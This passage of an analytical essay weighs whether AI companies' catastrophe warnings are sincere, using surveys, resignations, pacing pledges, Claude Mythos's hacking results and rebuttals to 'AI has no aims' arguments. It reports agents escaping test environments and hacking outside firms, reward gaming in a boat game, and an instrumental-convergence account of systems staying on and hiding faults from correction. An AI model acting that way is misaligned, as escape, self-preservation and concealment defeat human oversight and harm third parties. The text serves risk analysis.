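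Resignations are stronger evidence, because the person who resigns gives up something definite. Coxon gave up his shares in Anthropic to leave, according to *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026), and did so about seven weeks before the company published its prospectus. He was also leaving the industry, Stanciuc reports, so no rival stood to gain from his warning. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. Other departures are harder to interpret. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI the same year, complaining that safety had taken second place to products, but joined Anthropic, a rival, within weeks.

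Sacrifices like Coxon's make it very likely that the person means what he says. They are weaker evidence that he is right, partly because the public hears only from the people who leave. If each employee had a one in a thousand chance of resigning over a danger that did not exist, a company with 5,000 employees would have a better than 99% chance of at least one such resignation. Many of the thousands who stay have said that they agree with Coxon, so their staying is not evidence that he is wrong.

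A survey reaches researchers beyond the most outspoken ones. Grace led the first large one in 2016. The 352 researchers who replied, 21% of those invited, had presented work at two leading AI conferences. Her team asked them to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among five possible long-run outcomes. The median probability for "Extremely Bad (e.g., human extinction)" was 5%.

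In October 2023, Grace and her colleagues ran a much larger survey of researchers who had published in six leading AI venues, and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. They asked one group for the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species, and the median answer was 5%. They asked another group for the probability that human *inability to control* advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and the median was 10%. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. Researchers who give a higher figure for the narrower event do not have a firm estimate, so the difference between 5% and 10% is unreliable.

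These medians are also an uncertain guide to the views of AI researchers in general, because 85% of the people invited in 2023 did not respond. If worried researchers were more likely to respond, the true median is lower. The survey also predates the agents that broke out of OpenAI's test environment in 2026. Still, it shows that many people who build AI but do not run AI companies thought extinction was a real possibility, although most respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Critics sometimes cite a survey from March 2025 instead. Brookings reports that 76% of the 475 AI researchers in that survey thought enlarging existing systems was unlikely to produce general intelligence. But the question covered only one route to powerful AI, and a researcher who doubted that route could still fear AI built another way.

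### What companies and their staff gave up

Economists call an action a costly signal if people who did not mean it would have to give up too much to imitate it. Three events of 2026 are candidates, and they differ a good deal in how much sacrifice they involved.

On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter about the automation of AI research. They wrote that progress might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and that competition prevented any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and political ways to pace this work. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed the letter.

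The signatories gave up little by signing. An Anthropic researcher runs no great risk by signing a letter that the company's chief executive has signed. The signatories requested the *means* of slowing down, so they committed nobody to slow down on any date. Still, the letter makes it hard to argue that warnings of danger come only from a few executives who are good at publicity. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, described a "deadly race" that no individual participant was willing to leave.

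Sceptics reply that people who believed AI was this dangerous would stop building it. When Anthropic floated the idea of a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said of Amodei, "I think he wants to keep going full speed ahead" (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*).

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names in its headline the standard defence of companies that warn about AI but keep building it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by competing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither competed. If a rival slows down, a company that keeps racing wins the market, and if the rival races, a company that slows down falls behind. A frightened company and a cynical one would therefore both keep building, so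 building is poor evidence of which kind a company is.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong illustrated the defence with hypothetical numbers. If things have an 80% chance of going well when your company moves fast, but only 60% when another company does, stopping alone is a bad bet. The reasoning is sound if the numbers are right, but every company can tell itself that it is the careful one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's racing makes others race harder, which the calculation leaves out.

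Anthropic seems to have given up more by delaying its next model than it would by signing a statement. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had postponed the model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted time to improve the security around its weights and the alignment of its models, and that no incident had prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which Amodei notes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead.

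Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company gave up that much. Another commenter asked whether this was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one set of models and been ready to use its computing power for later stages of training. A third replied that an employee might well expose such a public falsehood. That risk offers some protection, but less than Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had asked for in September. Discussing earlier slowdowns with Fortune (2026), he called for predictable pacing that others could verify, instead of ad hoc decisions.

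Critics who take the danger more seriously than Anthropic does think the delay achieves almost nothing. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, estimated the delay's effect using a model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the 42-day delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 6% of its length, although the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small partly because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

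Amodei also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's policy to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he changes the slower speed from 50 to 85.

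These estimates show how little safety the public gained, not how much the company gave up. A firm could lose half its lead and give the world only three extra days. Only what the company gave up bears on its motive, and on that question the share price slightly favours the sceptics. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the news. The shares had dipped below $83 the week before, and the figures imply that they had already recovered to about $91.50 just before the rise. One morning's trading can't show that the delay was good for business, but investors plainly did not treat it as a serious loss.

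OpenAI's pause was shorter and more complete. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that it had already paused some frontier training in August, when an unreleased model escaped its test environment. OpenAI has said that pausing hurt its competitive position, which is surely true, since it had expensive chips ready to use and its rivals did not stop. However, a company whose software has just escaped has ordinary reasons to halt, including lawsuits and the fear of a second incident. A chemical firm would shut a leaking plant without believing that chemistry threatens humanity. The escapes are therefore better evidence of danger than the company's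 reaction to them.

Amodei says Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a large part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz thinks this is sometimes true and sometimes not, and adds that outside pressure has occasionally forced the company's hand. His assessment seems fair, and such a mixed record is hard to explain if nobody at these companies believes the warnings. It is consistent with people who believe them and also want to win.

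Seymour and Serazio could accept this, because both allow that the people giving the warnings may be sincere. A sincere warning can impress investors as much as a cynical one, perhaps more. Sincere people can also be wrong. In 1993 the computer scientist Vernor Vinge, who had no AI company, predicted that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, but they still did not exist at the end of 2023.

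### How much a warning should change anyone's mind

Suppose, though, that the critics are right about motive, and that a company warns of danger largely because warning pays. What follows about the danger? Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives an exact answer. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(warning if danger is real) / P(warning if it is not)

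The prior odds are what someone believed before hearing the warning, and the posterior odds are what she should believe afterwards. The fraction compares how likely the company was to give the warning if the danger is real with how likely it was to give it if the danger isn't. The table below is for someone who starts by thinking there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, which is odds of 1 to 9. The percentages in the first two columns are invented to show how the rule works.

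| Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance of a warning if it is not | Ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 1 to 6 | about 14% |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 45% | 90% | 0.5 | 1 to 18 | about 5% |

The middle row shows the marketing argument at its strongest. If a company would warn whether or not its product was dangerous, its warning is not evidence either way, and the listener should stay at 10%. Learning that warnings are profitable raises the figure in the second column, because profit gives a company with a harmless product a reason to warn. This lowers the ratio towards 1 and cancels any increase the listener had made because of the warning, but it doesn't by itself take her estimate below 10%. A critic who argues that the warnings are false because companies profit from them must show that the bottom row applies,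 and the profit motive alone doesn't show that.

A company's warning would be evidence against the danger if the company were more likely to give it when the danger was not real. This could happen because a company that knows its product could kill people has reason to keep quiet, as tobacco companies did, while a company with a harmless product can call it dangerous without risk. To show that AI companies behave this way, a critic could look for a pattern in which they warn loudly when they find nothing in internal tests and fall silent when they find trouble. Internal documents in which executives called the danger imaginary would be stronger evidence, because those executives know their systems better than outsiders do.

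Public evidence from 2026 suggests that the warnings are not just marketing. Axios describes Altman as a leading proponent of faster development, but after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face and Modal Labs, he said that the industry might have to pace itself. He talked more about danger after these incidents, as we would expect if they had prompted his warnings. However, outsiders learn mostly about the incidents that companies disclose.

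The rule also applies to silence. With the figures in the top row, a company is four times as likely to say nothing if the danger is unreal (40%) as if it is real (10%), so silence should lower a listener's estimate of the chance that the danger is real from 10% to under 3%. To be consistent, anyone who would have found the companies' silence reassuring must find their warnings at least slightly worrying.

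The number of warnings can mislead as badly as the motives behind them. *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,171 signatures at one count. Suppose each signature had a likelihood ratio of only 1.01. Multiplying the ratios as if the signatures were independent gives more than 100,000, enough to turn a 10% chance of danger into near certainty. That result is absurd, because the signatories work in the same few places and have read the same books. A single warning from someone who examined the evidence separately, and had expected to find no danger, could be stronger evidence than several hundred of theirs.

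Some people who dismiss the danger have commercial interests too. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that most AI runs on, told a journalist in 2023 that AI was no different from how microwaves work. In 2016 Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. A chip-maker would probably offer reassurance whether or not AI was dangerous, so Huang's deserves about as much weight as a warning from a company that would warn regardless. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy harshly criticise the sceptics' arguments but decline to say whether any sceptic has a hidden motive.

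Brookings discloses that Meta is among its donors and says no donation influenced its article, which called existential risk a distant problem. The article's main reason was that AI agents in July 2025 were nowhere near doing AI research at the level of a human technician. Agents have since improved enough to make that claim out of date. Readers could learn this from what the agents did, but not from the list of donors.

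## Two models withheld as too dangerous: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos

AI companies have held back finished models because of what people might do with them. The two best-known cases are OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos in 2026. Outsiders can compare these decisions with what followed, which nobody can yet do with warnings about superintelligence.

### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, on 14 February 2019. It could continue a prompt for several paragraphs in passable English. Its most famous sample was a news report about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. OpenAI worried that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam, so it released only a version about a twelfth of the size and withheld the training data and training code. The company called this an experiment and said it was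 not sure the decision was right. Newspapers expressed less doubt and usually described the model as "too dangerous to release".

OpenAI published larger versions in May and August and the full model on 5 November 2019, watching for misuse between releases. In November it reported that it had found no strong evidence of misuse, although its partners had shown that it was possible. Researchers at one partner, the Middlebury Institute, had trained GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. That autumn a Harvard student, Max Weiss, used GPT-2 to write 1,001 comments for an American government consultation on health insurance in Idaho. They made up more than half of the comments received, and Weiss then withdrew them. Withholding the model could not have worked for long, because two Brown University graduates published their own copy in August, made with about $50,000 worth of computing.

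Critics treat the withholding of GPT-2 as the first publicity of its kind, and some saw it that way at the time. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton titled a blog post "OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues". Two people involved with GPT-2 later helped found Anthropic, which developed Mythos. Dario Amodei had co-written the GPT-2 paper, and Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, had defended the decision to withhold the model. The warning was too gloomy about GPT-2 itself, but it was an early forecast of the problems with easily produced machine-written text. Seven years later, volunteers who maintain free software were coping with a flood of worthless bug reports that other people had generated with AI.

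### What Anthropic claimed for Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model generally because of its skill at breaking into software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reported that, when a user told it to, Mythos could find previously unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser and write exploits, which are programs that use such flaws to attack. Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times.

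The researchers put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and had the model rank each file by how likely it was to contain interesting flaws. Separate copies of the model then examined the most promising files, with a prompt that amounted to one sentence asking them to find a security vulnerability. Each copy read the code, ran the program to test its guesses and wrote a report, and a final copy weeded out trivial findings. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, cost less than $20,000 and found dozens of flaws.

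One of those flaws was 27 years old. OpenBSD compared the positions of pieces of incoming data by subtracting one 32-bit number from another, which gives the wrong sign if the two are about two billion apart. An attacker could send a position that passed as both below a low mark and above a high one. The programmers had not allowed for this apparently impossible case, so it crashed the machine.

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could repair important software before others built similar models. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Finds 10,000+ CVEs in One Month* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the participants. OpenAI was already preparing a similar model for an equally small group, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

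BBC Future responded that month with *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them*, and security researchers soon complained that Anthropic had given no false-positive rate, the share of reported flaws that aren't real. Without one, most of the "thousands" of reported vulnerabilities could be mistakes. Carlini and colleagues did report that human reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases, but 198 is a small part of several thousand. They also conceded that some claims were hard to verify, because over 99% of the flaws were still unfixed and publishing the details would have helped attackers. To partly address this, they published cryptographic fingerprints of several withheld reports, so that anyone could later confirm that Anthropic had not altered them.

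Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) argues more generally that companies volunteer documents describing their models' alarming behaviour because fear is excellent advertising. It notes that OpenAI's account of one episode with GPT-4 omitted the prompts and human help behind it. This is a good reason to prefer tests that the company did not run.

### Whether the ability was real

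The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran such tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles. Before April 2025, no model could solve any at that level. AISI also had Mythos attack a simulated company network, where taking full control requires 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

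The simulated network had no defenders, however, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. The model also failed to complete a second simulation involving industrial equipment. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that by mid-May a newer version had completed the industrial simulation in 3 of 10 attempts and the first simulation in 6 of 10.

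Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one Firefox release while testing Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Opus 4.6 had earlier found 22 in two weeks, according to *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, but the flaws were real enough that it fixed all 271.

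Anthropic supplied a version of the missing rate in May. Reviewers, nearly all of them from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the flaws that Mythos rated high or critical. They found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% deserved so serious a rating. The public dashboard that Anthropic (2026) maintains gives later totals, for all its models and all levels of severity:

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Number |
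|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities that the models found | 37,966 |
| Findings that outside firms checked | 6,376 |
| Findings that those firms judged real | 6,009 |
| Reports to maintainers after an outside check | 1,862 |
| Reports to maintainers without one | 3,225 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers have since fixed | 629 |

The second and third rows give a success rate of 94.2%, but this doesn't fully answer the critics. It covers only 17% of the findings, and Anthropic sends the most serious ones for checking first, so the rate may not hold for the rest. Findings also count as real if somebody else had already reported them, or if the maintainer sees no need to fix them. Nearly two-thirds of the reports that maintainers received had not gone through the check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything.

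Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the severity ratings that Claude and software maintainers gave the same cases. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

The most detailed account comes from curl, a free tool that many programs use to transfer data. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, reported in May that Mythos had found five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His team accepted one, which was low severity. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that a community effort then found 18 more, including one that had been in the code for 25 years and so was there when Mythos examined it.

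In November a newer Anthropic service sent curl 45 more reports. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, counted five real vulnerabilities, all minor, and 36 bugs with no bearing on security. Three of the other four reports described no bug at all, and the last proposed a change that would have created the weakness it described. He considered the reports high quality but said the service labeled bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. His team had also recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. He does not know which model the service uses.

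The ability was therefore real and a large advance on the previous model, but the raw totals made its results look more impressive than they were. Curl may also be an unusually hard target, because people have examined its code for decades.

### Whether the harm was as large as implied

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, has tracked Glasswing since its launch to see whether it was hype. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports his November count of 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that maintainers had received but not marked as fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that Anthropic's own total of 629 is higher because it includes every fix that maintainers have released, whether or not they replied to the report. By either count, maintainers had fixed a small minority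 of the flaws reported to them, somewhere between 4% and 12%.

The low number of fixes counts against Glasswing, whose purpose was to get software repaired before attackers had similar tools, but it is poor evidence that the danger was invented. Volunteers do much of the repair work, and Anthropic reported in May that some had asked it to slow down. If most of the reported flaws are real, fewer fixes mean that more of them remain open to attack.

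Actual attacks are a better measure. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity traced 442 entries in the public register of vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total. Attackers had exploited two of them, or 0.45%, which is well under the usual rate. But defenders found these flaws first and told the developers privately, which ought to keep the figure low even if the flaws were dangerous.

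The French technology site Clubic reported in November 2026 that the register had passed 100,000 new vulnerabilities for the year, over twice the total for 2025. It also reported that VulnCheck credited AI with most of the surge, and that the share exploited had stayed near 1.4%. At that rate, the number of exploited vulnerabilities rose from fewer than 700 in 2025 to about 1,400, although critics can fairly point out that the extra flaws have not been unusually attractive to attackers.

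Even that comparison is rough, because attackers have had little time to use the newest flaws, and people who search harder find more. Epoch AI, a research group, counted serious vulnerabilities using only reports from 21 major organisations, such as Microsoft and Apple. The June count was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly count before the Mythos announcement, though Epoch notes that search effort can affect its figures too.

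So far the clearest harm has been to maintainers. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, announced that curl would handle all but the most serious vulnerability reports in public from 26 October, because an "avalanche" of reports had overloaded every key maintainer. Two days later he explained that they could not ignore the reports, because AI-written ones had become "typically accurate and correct".

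None of this comes near a catastrophe, and Carlini and colleagues had not predicted one. They expected a "tumultuous" transition, after which defenders would benefit more than attackers. No one can tell from the record whether a general release in April would have made the transition worse, because one would expect a quiet year both if the danger was exaggerated and if holding the model back worked. GPT-2 is easier to judge, since OpenAI did eventually release all of it and little happened.

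### What the companies gained

OpenAI had no commercial product in 2019, so GPT-2's notoriety could not have raised sales. But the company was looking for investors, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, while OpenAI was still withholding the full model. Nobody has shown that the publicity influenced Microsoft, which could judge the technology for itself.

Mythos clearly brought Anthropic attention. Stenberg called the launch an "amazingly successful marketing stunt" in *Mythos Finds a Curl Vulnerability* (2026), though curl still signed up for Anthropic's scans in the autumn. Less than a month after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool that finds and repairs flaws in business customers' code. Customers used it with Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale, so alarm about Mythos could help sell a product that Anthropic did not consider too dangerous to release.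 But Anthropic also gave up whatever it would have earned by selling its best model to everyone, while OpenAI was close behind. The company probably gained overall, but its published accounts do not separate the effect of the warning from the effect of having a better model.

### A company that advertised less hacking skill

The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. In October 2026 it announced that this had lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. This doesn't fit the idea that companies want their models to look as dangerous as possible because danger sells.

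Moonshot had particular reasons to do this. It makes open-weight models, which it cannot withdraw or monitor once they are released. British and American government testers had examined its previous model, Kimi K3, in July. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that K3 was well behind the leading American models at hacking, but did not refuse to help with attacks. A reputation for carelessness could drive away customers and lead to restrictions abroad.

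A cynic can reply that by announcing both numbers, Moonshot still advertised how capable the model would have been. That is possible, but if companies benefit equally from boasting of danger and from reducing it, the marketing theory no longer predicts much about what they will do.

The reduction was also modest. Kimi K3 had scored 33% on the same test, so its successor was far better at hacking even with that material missing. Carlini and colleagues offer a likely reason. They had not trained Mythos specifically to hack, and its skill came from general improvements in programming and reasoning. Moonshot could not remove such improvements from its own model without making it worse at the work its customers want. It published the weights on 4 November, with most of the model's hacking skill intact.

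## The argument that AI has no aims and too little ability to do great harm

A model that is good at breaking into software does no harm until something directs it at a target. Many people who accept the incapacity argument think only a person can direct it, because an AI system has no aims of its own. Others accept that AI might one day have aims, but doubt that current methods will make it capable enough for those aims to matter.

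### Thermostats and chess programs

Seymour, writing in Jacobin, gives the fullest argument that AI has no aims. He argues that a large language model is a fixed function that runs when somebody uses it, has no inner life and does nothing between uses. He accepts that researchers may find it useful to talk as if it had goals. Philosophers call this the intentional stance, and people adopt it when they say that a thermostat "wants" the room at 20 degrees. But a goal in this sense is only a pattern that observers notice in the machine's output, and Seymour denies that such a pattern is a real cause. He accuses those who warn of catastrophe of starting with goals as a manner of speaking and then treating them as real causes that can produce further goals, such as self-preservation.

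The step he attacks is usually called instrumental convergence. Swoboda and colleagues distinguish a system's final goal, which is what it ultimately aims at, from its instrumental goals, which help it get there. Some instrumental goals help with almost any final goal. Staying on is one, because a system that is off cannot finish its task. Others are gaining resources, becoming more capable, and keeping people from changing the final goal. On this account, a system could try to stay on without anyone having programmed it to want to survive.

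Seymour is right that a machine can behave as if it had a goal without ever forming a subgoal. A thermostat never forms one because it doesn't plan, not because it lacks an inner life. A chess program has no inner life either, but it looks ahead and chooses moves that lead towards a win. In 2017 DeepMind gave its program AlphaZero only the rules of chess, and AlphaZero learned to protect its queen because players who lose their queen tend to lose the game. Protecting the queen is a subgoal in the only sense that instrumental convergence requires.

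The risk from language models, then, depends on how well they plan and what they can act on. Seymour's description fits a model's weights, which stay the same from one use to the next. It fits an agent less well, because an agent runs the model repeatedly, feeds it the results of its last action and often keeps notes in files. That surrounding software provides the persistence that Seymour finds missing. Companies have disclosed that their agents left test environments and hacked other systems, and such a hack does the same damage whether or not the agent has real goals.

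Part of Seymour's argument is still right despite this reply. He says that describing a model as having goals predicts its behaviour well "in a range of tested circumstances", and a pattern found in tests may not hold elsewhere. This is a reason to doubt confident stories in which an AI system pursues one hidden purpose for years, and equally to doubt that a model which behaved well in tests will behave well after release.

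### Faults that programmers can correct

Mueller bases his version of the argument on a boat-racing video game, in which a program learned that it could earn more points by circling the course than by finishing the race. According to Georgia Tech's account of his research, he says the fault lay in how the game awarded points and the machine had shown no autonomy. He compares the program to a company that obeys the letter of a regulation but defeats its purpose. He says computer scientists can reprogram a machine when it does something wrong.

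People who worry about AI often cite the same game and agree with Mueller about what went wrong, but they find it less reassuring. Anyone watching the screen could see the boat going in circles, nothing depended on the result, and the designers could change the scoring and start again. In more serious cases, somebody has to notice the fault, know how to fix it, and fix it before the damage is done. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of weights, so engineers also can't correct it by finding and rewriting a faulty line. They train it further and test whether the behaviour has changed, but no set of tests covers every situation the model will meet. If instrumental convergence is right, a capable enough system would also have a reason to hide the fault, because correction would stop it from reaching its goal.

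Mueller's comparison with regulation supports a more cautious conclusion than the one he draws. Governments tightened the rules for banks after 2008, but by then the banks' cleverness had helped to cause a worldwide recession. Still, his account fits the incidents that companies have disclosed so far, in which people found out what the systems had done and stopped them. Those incidents were accidents by the definitions used earlier. His argument fails only if correction stops working at some level of ability, which nobody has observed.

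### Harm that people intend, and harm they blunder into

People can misuse a machine that has no aims of its own. Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant around 2010, had no aims, but the people who built it did. Swoboda and colleagues give a case closer to AI, in which researchers showed in 2022 that a system for designing medicines could just as easily propose thousands of possible chemical weapons. Somebody would still have to make the weapons, but the incapacity argument's premise that a catastrophe requires hostile machine aims fails in cases of misuse, whether or not AI systems have goals of their own.

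Some critics accept that people are the source of the harm and treat it as a reason to stop worrying about superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Argument from Human Frailty. By frailty they mean ordinary human limits such as ignorance, recklessness, selfishness and misplaced trust, whether in the people who design AI, the people who use it or the people who regulate it. Slightly simplified, their version runs:

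1. AI poses an existential risk only where human frailty plays a part.
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. So people can reduce the risk in this way.
4. There are good reasons to reduce those frailties anyway.
5. If 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to spend much on scenarios of superintelligence or AI takeover.
6. So there is little need to spend much on them.

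Swoboda and colleagues find the fifth step unconvincing because a government can fund both kinds of work, and may have to study takeover scenarios to learn which human failings would matter most in them. They also doubt the first step, because several groups of researchers, each acting sensibly and unaware of the others, might produce results that become dangerous in combination. A defender can answer that failing to coordinate is also a frailty. But if every such failure counts, every technological disaster results from frailty, and the premise no longer helps anyone decide what to do.

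Their remaining objections are that humanity may get only one chance with a superintelligence, whereas it could learn from its mistakes with other technologies, and that people may be unable to overcome their frailties well enough. They point to Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, whose assessments of the danger differ so widely that at least one of these leading experts must be badly wrong. The objection about frailty bears on the second step, which is weaker than it looks because a condition can be necessary for a disaster and still be a poor place to intervene. House fires need oxygen, for example, but people don't prevent them by removing the oxygen from houses.

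The argument is strongest for disasters that people can already picture. Newport compares OpenAI's hacking experiment to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on a motorway in the hope that one will avoid crashing for long enough to win a navigation contest. Ordinary care would have prevented the damage, and recognising this took no theory of superintelligence. But the argument is about what to spend money on. It doesn't support the view that AI cannot cause a catastrophe, because reckless use of a powerful tool is one of the likelier ways to cause one.

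### Why some critics think current methods will fall short

Newport argues that AI companies are nowhere near superintelligence. He thinks it may not be possible, and that if it is, it will take many more technical innovations. He also argues that the systems that beat people at board games, predict the shapes of proteins and drive cars have very little to do with language models, so their success is no evidence that larger language models will become superintelligent. The companies answer that their models will write better versions of themselves. Newport regards this as a rehash of I. J. Good's idea from 1965, and as a way to discuss science fiction without engaging with technical details.

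Since his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), Marcus has argued that neural networks do well on cases like those they trained on and fail unpredictably on unfamiliar ones. He thinks they lack reliable internal models of the world, and that developers will have to combine them with older techniques that handle explicit rules and symbols. In September 2026, he added that even a machine with the motive and intelligence to fight humanity would still have to win, and complained that the people who warn of extinction know nothing about how wars work. Whether such a machine could win depends partly on physical obstacles, which more intelligence may or may not overcome.

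Both men claim that today's methods will reach their limits, but neither says that AI is useless, and Marcus expects superintelligence eventually. Their claim would look weaker if those methods kept producing large gains on long and difficult work, and weaker still if AI systems began to speed up AI research.

### What the models could do by late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can finish. To determine each task's length, it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put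 it at up to 27 hours for public models and estimated that it was doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate of about tenfold a year. The later figure comes from a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers, so the two are not strictly comparable.

A 27-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can replace an employee for three days. METR's guide, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that the tasks are self-contained and fully specified, while most real work depends on earlier conversations and familiarity with a project. The guide suggests thinking of a two-hour task as what a new recruit or freelancer could do in two hours.

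The models also remain weak at tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). People also did better than the models at scoring philosophical arguments. Much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming has come from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for correct results. This method is harder to use for tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success may take years to show.

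Ramez Naam thinks the famous charts mislead people for a related reason. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections based on METR's tests with data from inside OpenAI and Google, at a stricter standard of 80% success. One projection for September gives a time horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times his central estimate of about 12 minutes for OpenAI's agents on real research tasks. Naam discusses the objection that some of these tasks may have been impossible for anyone, which would make the agents look worse than they are. But anyone who treats time horizons as a forecast of what AI will do in an office should explain a gap that large.

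The most striking single result is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI systems can only rearrange what is in their training data. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to prove since 1859. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that he found the proof with Claude. It was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach, but Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying he was "far outpaced" by Claude near the end.

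Newport can still say that mathematics is the most favourable case, since a computer can check a proof but not a military strategy or a business plan. He can also point out that reinforcement learning is more than "simply scaling" a language model. That second reply defends the wording of his claim but weakens its point, because if developers can keep adding techniques that work, it matters little that size alone would not have been enough.

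### AI at work on AI

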